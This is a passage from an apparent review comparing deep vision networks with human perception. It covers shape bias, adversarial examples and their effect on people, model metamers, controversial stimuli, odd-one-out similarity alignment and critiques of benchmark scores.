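Baker and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks could not learn to classify by global form alone, even with training designed for it, but they left the matter open. A strong version of that suspicion is less likely to be right, because some convolutional networks have learned contour integration with further training. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, also found that such networks can use fairly long-range relations between features. Training on sketches encouraged this more than training on textures. However, the networks learned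 the arrangement of features only up to an intermediate level of detail, whereas people seem to represent the whole object.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks without feedback will remain biased towards texture whatever their training data, and that only new architectures that integrate information across the whole image will solve the problem. The anagram results give this some support, because the most successful networks were transformers. But connecting every patch with every other was not enough by itself, since the transformer trained on labels scored only 23.61%.

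The results suggest that the standard architectures can recognise objects from overall form, but that ordinary training on labelled photographs leaves this ability undeveloped or unused. The evidence is strong for transformers, since some of them use global form on anagrams without special training for the task. It is weaker for convolutional networks. The networks in the anagram test that had learned from text or without any labels were all transformers, so the test does not show how a convolutional network would do after the same training on the same images.

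## Images computed from the networks themselves

Researchers design silhouettes, cue-conflict images and visual anagrams around a guess about which feature matters. They can also compute test images from the network itself, without such a guess. Backpropagation, which guides changes to the weights during training, can also calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect any value the network computes. A program can use this information to adjust an image step by step until the network responds in a chosen way.

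Researchers use the networks themselves to compute three kinds of image. Adversarial images contain a change that people barely notice but that alters the network's answer. Model metamers produce the same response in a network as a natural image, though they may look nothing like it to people. Controversial stimuli make two networks disagree, so researchers can test which network better matches human answers.

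### Small changes that alter the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f(x + r) is the network's label for the changed image, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact minimum is hard to find for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it.

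Computed changes that were very hard to see made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the noise made the digits hard for people to read.

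Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this weakness mainly to the networks' largely linear behavior. For example, a unit might add up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 100. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 1.

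Many adversarial images also fool networks other than the one used to compute them. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered for each of six small classifiers on the others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some images also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of digits. The changes therefore cannot depend only on accidents of one network's training.

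### Features that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the changes transfer because they contain real information about the classes. In their account, a feature is any number f(x) that can be computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, they define two properties:

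- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image.

Suppose a faint pattern averages +0.2 in dogs (y = +1) and −0.2 in cats (y = −1), and an invisible change to the image can shift it by 0.5 either way. The pattern is useful because its value multiplied by the label averages 0.2, but it is non-robust because the worst change lowers that average to −0.3. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

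Their main experiment tested whether a network can learn from such features alone. For each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the researchers picked a new class at random, computed a small change that made a standard network classify the photograph as that class, and gave the altered photograph the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked as a ship and a truck as a frog. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on only these images, and it assigned the correct labels to unaltered photographs with good accuracy.

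Because the new labels were random, the network could not have learned to predict them from the visible objects. It must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned also worked on real photographs. This is strong evidence that ordinary images contain predictive patterns that people overlook. It does not show that all adversarial images depend on such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher's examples that do not.

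In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that the patterns are generally useful. They made training images containing only the non-robust features of a standard classifier, then measured how well networks trained on these images could support classification. On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reached when trained on ordinary photographs. A diffusion model, which needs no labels, reached only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. The non-robust features seem to be shortcuts that serve one training objective, which limits the original claim but doesn't overturn it.

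The changes may also mean something to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that several networks produced for the same image. The noise specific to each network tended to cancel out, and in one case a frog-like shape appeared.

### People shown the same images

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool networks also affect people who see them only briefly. They computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, after adding to some of the networks a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. People could notice the changes but, with unlimited time, generally still gave the object the same name. In the experiment, thirty-eight people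 saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two names, such as cat and dog.

People made more errors on these images than on images with the same change turned upside down. The upside-down change hardly affected networks. In other trials, neither choice was right, such as when people saw an airplane altered towards "dog" and chose between cat and dog. More than half the time, they chose the class that the change favoured, so the changes did more than make the objects harder to see.

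The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data, and estimates that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial changes than with the upside-down ones. The changes succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to compute the images. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rates were 13.5% with the adversarial changes and 8.9% with the upside-down ones. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from changes that covered important details.

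Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time and asked most of them to guess the network's answer. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels as objects with high confidence. In the first experiment, people choosing between the network's label and a random one picked the network's 74% of the time. For later experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was between 81% and 91%.

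Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. In the test with 48 labels and 48 images, a person who matched the network on two images counted as agreeing with it, so about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people matched the network.

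| Images and choices | Average match | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine choices | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
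| Objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People can agree with a network more often than chance without seeing the object it names. One image that a network labelled "volcano" contained a bright orange curve, which is enough to rule out most random labels. Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people ten images, each with the network's label and three alternatives that could contain the same features. For the volcano, these were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another 100 people, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

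In another experiment, the researchers computed new static-like images for two ImageNet-trained networks. People asked to pick the image that matched a given class did no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone had doubted that people could decipher small changes spread across a whole photograph, but suggested that the sharpness of human eyesight might be the limit, rather than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because many adversarial images depend on features that people see clearly and ignore.

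Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes without a time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same omelette, so people could not choose based on the object itself. In other trials, people saw the same pair but chose which looked more like the other class, which controlled for a general preference for one of the pictures.

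With changes of at most two brightness levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to compute the images made it 85.3% of the time. If an observer follows the change on some trials and guesses on the rest, these scores correspond to following it on 4% and about 71% of trials. The human effect was statistically reliable and grew with larger changes, but even at the largest size, 16 levels, people made relatively few errors when asked to name the object.

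When the two appeared side by side, people were more sensitive to changes computed from vision transformers than to those computed from convolutional networks. This may be because the transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely. When people judged each kind separately, the predicted choice rates were 52.5% and 51.5%, too close to establish a difference.

### Natural images and their metamers

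Adversarial images test whether a network ignores changes that people ignore. A network could pass this test and still ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested for this second failure in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). The term "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where two physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

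To make a metamer, a program records a network's responses to a natural image at one layer or stage. It then adjusts the pixels of a random noise image until they produce nearly the same responses at that stage. In a network that passes information in only one direction, later stages receive only these responses, so their own responses and the final answer match too. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its responses matched the original's far more closely than two random natural images' responses match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

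People classified the metamers into 16 everyday categories. Metamers from the early stages were easy to recognise and looked much like the originals. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones, where many images looked like noise. The pattern held for five standard networks and five trained on larger datasets. It also held for networks trained without labels and for those trained on repainted photographs to reduce their reliance on texture.

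Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results, so the mismatch is not specific to vision. Twenty people tried to identify the word in the middle of each two-second clip, choosing from 793 words. Metamers generated from the networks' late stages mostly sounded like noise to the listeners, while the networks still identified the words.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from standard networks, even though different networks make similar errors on ordinary images and the same adversarial changes often cause errors in more than one of them. This may be because networks trained on similar photographs learn to respond to similar features but differ in which variations they learn to ignore.

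People might also have private metamers of this kind. Nobody can check this with the same method, because it requires access to every response inside the system. *MAME* describes an alternative that uses people's perceptual judgments to guide the search. Feather and colleagues argue that private metamers are not inevitable in a recognition system, because some changes to a network's training or architecture greatly reduce them.

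### What adversarial training changes

The most effective of these changes was adversarial training. At each step, the training program computes a small change that would mislead the network, adds it to the training image and keeps the original label. The training objective becomes:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over small changes δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Features that a small change can reverse are of little use under this objective, so the network has to rely on more stable ones. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and a new network trained on it in the ordinary way became considerably harder to mislead. Li, Wang and colleagues found much less resistance when they used stronger attacks, so the stability of these features is partly in doubt.

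In all the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, adversarial training made visual metamers easier for people to recognise. Adding random changes of the same size during training did not help. Even after adversarial training, late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than natural images. With only 16 categories to choose from, people can score above chance on severely distorted images, so the recognition rates may make the metamers seem clearer than they are.

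The gain does not seem to come from resistance to adversarial changes as such. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and metamer recognition was not statistically significant (0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one far better. That version smooths its internal responses before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. In Neuroscience News' *Neural Networks’ Unique Perceptions*, Feather says it is unknown why adversarial training has such a large effect.

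Adversarial training also does not make a network more human-like in every respect, as the results on single-cue images and visual anagrams show.

### Making two networks disagree

Adversarial images and metamers show that a network differs from people, but they are less suited to deciding which of two networks differs more. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore computed images on which two models give incompatible answers. For models A and B and classes a and b, they scored an image x by:

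c(x) = min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability model A assigns to class a being present in the image. Each class has its own yes-or-no probability, so a model can give high probabilities to several digits at once, or to none. Suppose model A gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, while model B gives 0.05 for a 7 and 0.80 for a 3. The four terms are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.80. The program starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. The researchers accepted images that reached 0.75. Because the two models disagree about these images, at least one of them must disagree with any answer a person gives.

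Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both models had learned only to tell the digits apart, the images usually looked meaningless to people. Even a network whose training included many pictures without digits found digits in such images. The Analysis by Synthesis model matched people's ratings best. It learns what examples of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image.

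A second experiment compared seven models with 60 people, using small photographs in ten classes. The Joint Energy Model, which learns both to assign labels and to estimate how likely an image is, matched people best. A standard network with the same architecture matched them less well, which suggests that the training objective matters. However, the Joint Energy Model also adjusted its early responses in 20 extra steps for each image, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

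No model in either experiment reached the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, which is how well other people's average ratings predict one person's. Adversarially trained networks came second with the photographs, and the Joint Energy Model was not significantly better than them on the controversial images alone.

### From worst cases to ordinary vision

The models ranked differently when Golan and colleagues considered only natural images. On ordinary digits, networks trained only to assign labels predicted human ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis did. On ordinary photographs, the best predictor was a standard network first trained on ImageNet. A controversial image can show that a model uses the wrong rule, but not how often that rule produces wrong answers in everyday use.

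Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in a photograph. This can work because owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Such a network could agree with people on nearly every ordinary photograph, yet a computed image could immediately reveal that it relies on camera traces. Worst-case images are therefore good evidence of which features a network uses, but not of how often it will fail.

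Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in small pockets that random sampling is unlikely to find. Zhou and Firestone add that when the adversarial change is very faint, slightly rotating or resizing the image often restores the network's original answer. Metamers also seem to measure something different from everyday robustness, since across 26 networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers was unrelated to the network's accuracy on distorted and unusual images.

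The comparison with people is also lopsided, because researchers can compute the worst change for a network but not for a human brain. The small effects measured in people come from images designed to mislead networks, and changes designed for a particular person might mislead that person much more. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any observer, human or machine, who makes mistakes on noisy images must also be vulnerable to some adversarial images.

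None of these experiments tested the large vision-language models of 2026, so the results may not fully apply to them. Earlier work reviewed by Veerabadran and colleagues found that networks became more resistant to adversarial changes as their training sets grew. The metamer results give less reason to expect that larger datasets alone will close the gap, since late-stage metamers from the networks trained on more data were still nearly unrecognisable to people.

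## Judgments of how similar objects are

A network that correctly labels a photograph of a lizard passes a recognition test whether it represents lizards as similar to snakes or to leaves. Similarity judgments can distinguish the two cases. They can also be collected for ordinary photographs, so that unfamiliar distortions or silhouettes cannot explain a difference between people and networks.

### The odd-one-out task

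In an odd-one-out task, people pick which of three objects is least like the other two. Given a dog, a cat and a hammer, nearly everyone would pick the hammer. A dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart are harder, because the cart could be grouped with the dog, since both involve animals, or with the canoe, since both are vehicles. People do not rate similarity on a scale, so differences in how they use such scales do not affect the results.

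Many studies take their images from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million judgments of triplets of these objects from 12,340 people. With one photograph per object, about 1.06 billion triplets are possible, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them.

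In a smaller experiment, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculate that one person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. That figure is the noise ceiling for THINGS.

### From a representation to a choice

A network can take the test without any training for it. Researchers take each image's representation from a layer near the output and calculate the similarity S of each pair of images, often by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The most similar pair belongs together, and the remaining image is the odd one out. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

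P(c is the odd one out) = exp(S_ab / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

Here S_ab is the similarity of images a and b, and the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favors the most similar pair. Suppose S_ab = 0.8, S_ac = 0.3, S_bc = 0.2 and T = 0.2. The three terms are exp(4) = 54.6, exp(1.5) = 4.5 and exp(1) = 2.7, so the probability that c is the odd one out is 54.6 / 61.8, or about 88%. The probabilities for b and a are 7% and 4%. If T were 1, c would still be the most likely choice, but with a probability of only 46%.

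### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that networks capture relations between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but miss relations between broad categories, such as dogs and fish, which look different but are both animals. In one vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background.

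To test this claim, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels, in which 473 people judged ImageNet photographs. It has three kinds of triplet:

- Broad triplets contain images from three different categories.
- Fine triplets contain three images from the same category.
- Class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another.

The researchers sampled evenly from 717 categories so that ImageNet's many dog breeds would not dominate. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matched the majority's. The table gives scores before any training on human judgments. SigLIP learned to match images with text, CapPa learned to write captions, and the two DINO networks learned from images without labels.

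| Observer | Broad | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, trained on labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| Medium vision transformer, trained on labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
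| One person compared with the majority of the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The large vision transformer was excellent at class boundaries but barely better than chance on broad triplets. This is understandable, because training on labels rewards a network for separating classes but does not directly reward it for placing two kinds of animal closer to each other than to a truck.

The evidence that networks make fine distinctions well is weaker. Most networks also fell well short of human agreement on fine triplets. DINOv2 reached 93% of the human figure on broad triplets and 88% on fine ones. Most of these networks captured the boundary between classes well. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found weaker agreement with people on broad similarity, but its fine-grained test concerned lower-level visual similarity. It further reports that networks closer to people on THINGS tended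 to have representations that people found easier to interpret.

A model that always matched the majority of all five people would score 100%, so the human figures in the table are not noise ceilings. On broad triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority about as often as a typical person did, but it was still far from predicting its choice perfectly.

The method of calculating similarity also accounts for part of the gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues left SigLIP's weights unchanged but applied a linear transformation to its output, which replaces each number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, plus a constant. They fitted this transformation to the human judgments of THINGS. SigLIP's score on broad triplets, which used different images, rose from 46.9% to 68.2%. Much of the necessary information was already in SigLIP's output, but the original similarity calculation gave it too little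 weight. The medium transformer trained on labels improved less with the same step, from 36.1% to 41.0%, so the similarity calculation explains less of that network's failure.

### Teaching networks human similarity

The obvious way to make a network's similarities more human-like is to train it on human judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two networks directly on the THINGS judgments, however, the networks overfitted and usually became worse at learning new classes. The researchers therefore used the human data to adjust one network, the teacher, and used the teacher to train others, the students:

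1. They took a large version of SigLIP as the teacher and fitted a linear transformation to the human judgments. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The fit used estimated probabilities for all three choices, so the teacher also learned which triplets divide people.
2. They grouped the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's adjusted similarities. They then assembled ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
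3. The teacher assigned probabilities to the three possible choices in each triplet, and the students trained to reproduce these probabilities.

For each triplet, the training program lowered the following loss, summed over the three choices:

loss = Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gave 88%, 7% and 4%, as in the earlier example, and the student gave one third to each choice, the loss would be about 0.66. An additional penalty kept the student's weights close to their original values, to preserve what it had already learned.

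After this training, all the students scored 65.7% to 68.6% on broad triplets, 58.9% to 62.9% on fine triplets, and 93.1% to 94.2% on class boundaries. Images from the same broad category generally moved closer together, and lizards moved towards other animals.

Some of the improvement did not depend on human judgments. In a control experiment, students learned from the same teacher without its human-based adjustment. The medium transformer trained on labels still rose from 36.1% to 56.2% on broad triplets, compared with 67.7% when it learned from the adjusted teacher. About two thirds of its gain therefore came from copying a better network. For DINOv2, the unadjusted teacher lowered the score from 57.4% to 49.4%, while the adjusted teacher raised it to 68.6%. In a further experiment, people judged triplets on which the two kinds of student disagreed. Every participant agreed more often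 with the students of the adjusted teacher.

The training also improved accuracy in one-shot learning, where a classifier gets a single labelled example of each class, in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at classifying pet breeds. But most of the improvement also occurred with the unadjusted teacher, and the human judgments added a small but statistically significant gain.

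Robustness improved on several tests. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The student models also did better when the training and test images showed different members of a category, such as different breeds of dog. SigLIP, however, became slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on artistic pictures of objects.

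**Uncertainty and response time.** People took longer over broad triplets (a median of 3.3 seconds) than over class boundaries (2.0 seconds). Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these times with each network's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the probabilities it gave the three choices. Entropy is zero when one choice has all the probability and highest when all three are equally likely. On broad triplets, the correlation between uncertainty and response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training. Afterwards it was 0.48 to 0.51 according to the paper's main text, but close to 0.4 according to its supplement.

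The trained networks were therefore less certain about triplets that people took longer to judge. Their uncertainty comes from a fixed calculation, so this match does not mean that they deliberated as people do. Some match was also to be expected, because the teacher had learned from estimates of human uncertainty and people respond more slowly to triplets on which they disagree.

### The properties behind the choices

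*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares the reasons behind people's and networks' choices as well as the choices themselves. It uses the THINGS judgments and 20 million simulated choices by the convolutional network VGG-16. For each set of choices, an algorithm searched for a small set of dimensions that could predict them. It gave every object a value of zero or more on each dimension, so that the value could represent how much of a property the object has. The algorithm found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

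Two members of the laboratory then labelled each dimension after looking at the images with high values on it, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, about what an object is or is for, such as "food-related". Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed visual and semantic properties. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from images and captions.

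Even dimensions that seemed to match differed somewhat. Animals had high values on people's animal dimension, but some of them had very low values on the network's closest equivalent. The network's dimension also had high values for cages and mesh, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals.

Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probabilities to find which dimension mattered most in a triplet. Suppose 0.6 of the 0.8 similarity between images a and b in the earlier example comes from an "animal" dimension, and c has a value of zero on it. Without that dimension, S_ab falls to 0.2, and the probability of choosing c drops from 88% to 27%. Across ten million triplets, semantic dimensions influenced human choices most, while visual and mixed dimensions had more influence on the network's. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network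 made the same choice based on different dimensions.

The instruction to focus on the object had little effect on people's answers. Mahner and colleagues tested it because the network had processed the whole image, so people might have been answering a different question. They gave 300 triplets to two new groups, telling one to focus on the object and the other on the entire image. The groups' answers agreed as closely as the variation within the object group allowed. Neither group had to ignore meaning and judge by appearance alone, so the results show which properties people use by default, which may differ from those they can use when asked.

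The contrast is less absolute in a later study of 162 networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each network and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. People labelled a representative sample of the dimensions. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed and 4% had no clear meaning, whereas 78% of the least shared had no clear meaning.

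The more widely shared half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, and the other half predicted 37%. However, the less shared half contributed just as much to the network's own similarities. Networks therefore seem to have many of the distinctions people use, but combine them with others that people do not use. This fits the earlier result with SigLIP, where a linear transformation greatly improved agreement with people without changing the network.

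### Similarity in context

The methods described so far assign each image a fixed position, so two images are equally similar whatever else is shown with them. People's judgments may depend on what else is in view. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart shown with a picture of a deer. The human choice for the odd one out was the canoe, presumably because the deer drew attention to animals. A model without context chose the dog.

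Their model uses the context image to change how much each direction in the representation counts. If x_i and x_j are the lists of numbers for two images and c is the context, the similarity is:

s(i, j, given c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

The matrix A_c contains weights that a small trained network computes from the context image. In a simplified version with two properties, the dog has 1 for "animal" and 0 for "vehicle", the canoe has 0 and 1, and the cart has 0.7 for both. Without context, the cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe, at 0.7. If the deer, as context, raises the weight of "animal" to 1.5 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.05 and its similarity to the canoe falls to 0.35, which makes the canoe the odd one out.

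Born and colleagues tested this model with six networks, including three of the students trained by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Taking the context into account improved the prediction of human choices by about 7 to 10 percentage points for each network. The student version of DINOv2, for example, reached 59.8% with a fixed transformation and 68.7% with context. Context therefore still helped networks that had already been trained on human similarity.

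This is weaker evidence about human perception than it first appears, because Born and colleagues did not compare people's judgments of the same triplet with and without context. In the experiment that supplied their data, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers made triplets from each answer by combining the two chosen images with one that the person had not chosen, which they counted as the odd one out. The central image served as the context. A model that knows the central image could therefore do well by picking whichever of the three is least like it, without changing how similar the three are to one another. The results show that the central image helps to predict people's answers, but not that it changed how they saw the other three.

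### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Many researchers fit a linear transformation to each network and then rank the networks by how well they predict human judgments. The top-ranked network is a natural candidate for the most human-like one. Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure would identify the right network if one of the candidates had produced the judgments.

The researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS. Several came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest. The researchers then used each fitted network in turn to simulate human answers, adjusting the temperature of its probabilities so that the answers were as variable as people's. Next, they fitted all 20 original networks to the simulated answers from scratch and tested them on new images. The network that generated the answers should have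 predicted them best.

The procedure identified the correct network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand simulated judgments, and less than half the time with 100,000. Random selection would be right 5% of the time. The procedure's success rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million judgments. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the rate fell to about 70%.

The transformation causes much of the problem because it is flexible. For a network with 768 outputs, the transformation has 589,824 adjustable weights, which can stretch, shrink and mix the original features until different networks give similar answers. The networks that changed most when fitted to human data were the hardest to identify afterwards. Limiting every network to 500 features did not help, so differences in the number of weights do not fully explain the problem.

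The errors also favoured particular networks. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP often ranked first on answers that another network had generated. Such a network could rank first on real human data because it is easy to adapt, even if its original representation is not the most human-like.

Ranking first in such a comparison is therefore poor evidence that a network represents objects as people do, especially when the top scores are close. Nor does the ranking reliably identify the broader type of network. With 30 networks and only three types of training objective, the best-fitting network had the correct type just 73.7% of the time. Real experiments are harder still, because none of the candidate networks matches the human brain exactly.

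The finding that training on human judgments makes networks better at predicting them still holds despite this problem, but the problem limits what the resulting scores can show. The student networks trained by Muttenthaler and colleagues ended within about three points of one another on broad triplets, so their final scores are of little use for judging which original network was most like people.

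Using the original similarities, or a transformation with fewer weights, makes networks easier to identify but much worse at predicting human choices. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the candidate networks disagree, as with controversial stimuli. They also suggest restricting the transformation, for example by preventing features from cancelling one another out.

### Knowledge that is not visual

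Recognition tests measure whether an observer can assign an object to the right class. Similarity judgments also depend on what the observer knows about that class. Someone may group a dog with a fish because both are alive, or a candle with a torch because of what they are for. In the Levels experiment, the instructions told people they could use either meaning or appearance. A network that chooses differently may therefore have detected the same visible features but lack the relevant knowledge or give it less weight.

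Some of this knowledge can be learned from language alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, made odd-one-out judgments about the 1,854 THINGS objects. An analysis of its choices produced 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, and the resulting representation closely resembled the one derived from human judgments. A close match on this task therefore does not by itself show that a system sees as people do.

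Access to language does not guarantee human-like choices either. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on people's odd-one-out choices and explanations for them. For each training triplet, they identified the human dimension that seemed to matter most and had a language model write an explanation based on it. The models' agreement with people improved, but only to 56% or 57%, compared with about 67% for humans. The explanations were inferred from people's choices and may not be the reasons people would have given.

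Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks with people on the similarity of small, distorted image patches, where it hardly matters what the object is. Teacher-student training changed agreement with people by less than two percentage points on these patches, compared with gains of 11 to 33 points on broad triplets. However, the patch test used the networks' early layers, while the training mainly targeted later ones.

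## Illusions, grouping and other effects from perceptual psychology

Psychologists have documented regularities in human vision for more than a century. For example, two equal lines look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and dots of the same colour seem to belong together. Experimenters test whether a network shares such an effect by showing it images that differ only in the feature that causes the effect in people, then checking whether its responses change as people's do.

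Illusions are especially useful for comparing networks with humans because a perfectly accurate system would not show them. Two systems can label a photograph correctly using different methods, but they are less likely to make the same specific mistake by chance.

### The case against prediction scores

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge networks mainly by effects such as illusions and grouping. At the time, many researchers described deep networks as the best models of human object recognition because they classified photographs most accurately and best predicted human errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues object that these predictions rarely show which visual features produced them. Shape and texture usually occur together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture could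 predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape.

They mainly criticize Brain-Score. Its data include recordings from monkeys that saw objects in systematically varied sizes, positions and orientations, and human responses to the 17 image sets from the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues. Brain-Score averages over these variations, so its score does not show whether, for example, removing texture affects a network the same way it affects people.

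Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, and "severe" tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) quotes a later version of the argument, in which predicting data better than a rival model does not meet even the weakest standard of evidence. In their 2022 article, Bowers and colleagues also claim that networks account for almost no findings from psychology.

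The journal invited commentaries, and the replies took different lines:

- Schrimpf, one of the researchers behind Brain-Score, and several co-authors objected that Bowers and colleagues had disputed the leading models without producing alternatives, and had avoided the public platforms for comparing models.
- Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, treat networks as a way of expressing many different hypotheses. On this view, the failure of one ImageNet classifier counts against that classifier and leaves other networks untouched.
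- *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) locates the remedy in training data and learning algorithms.

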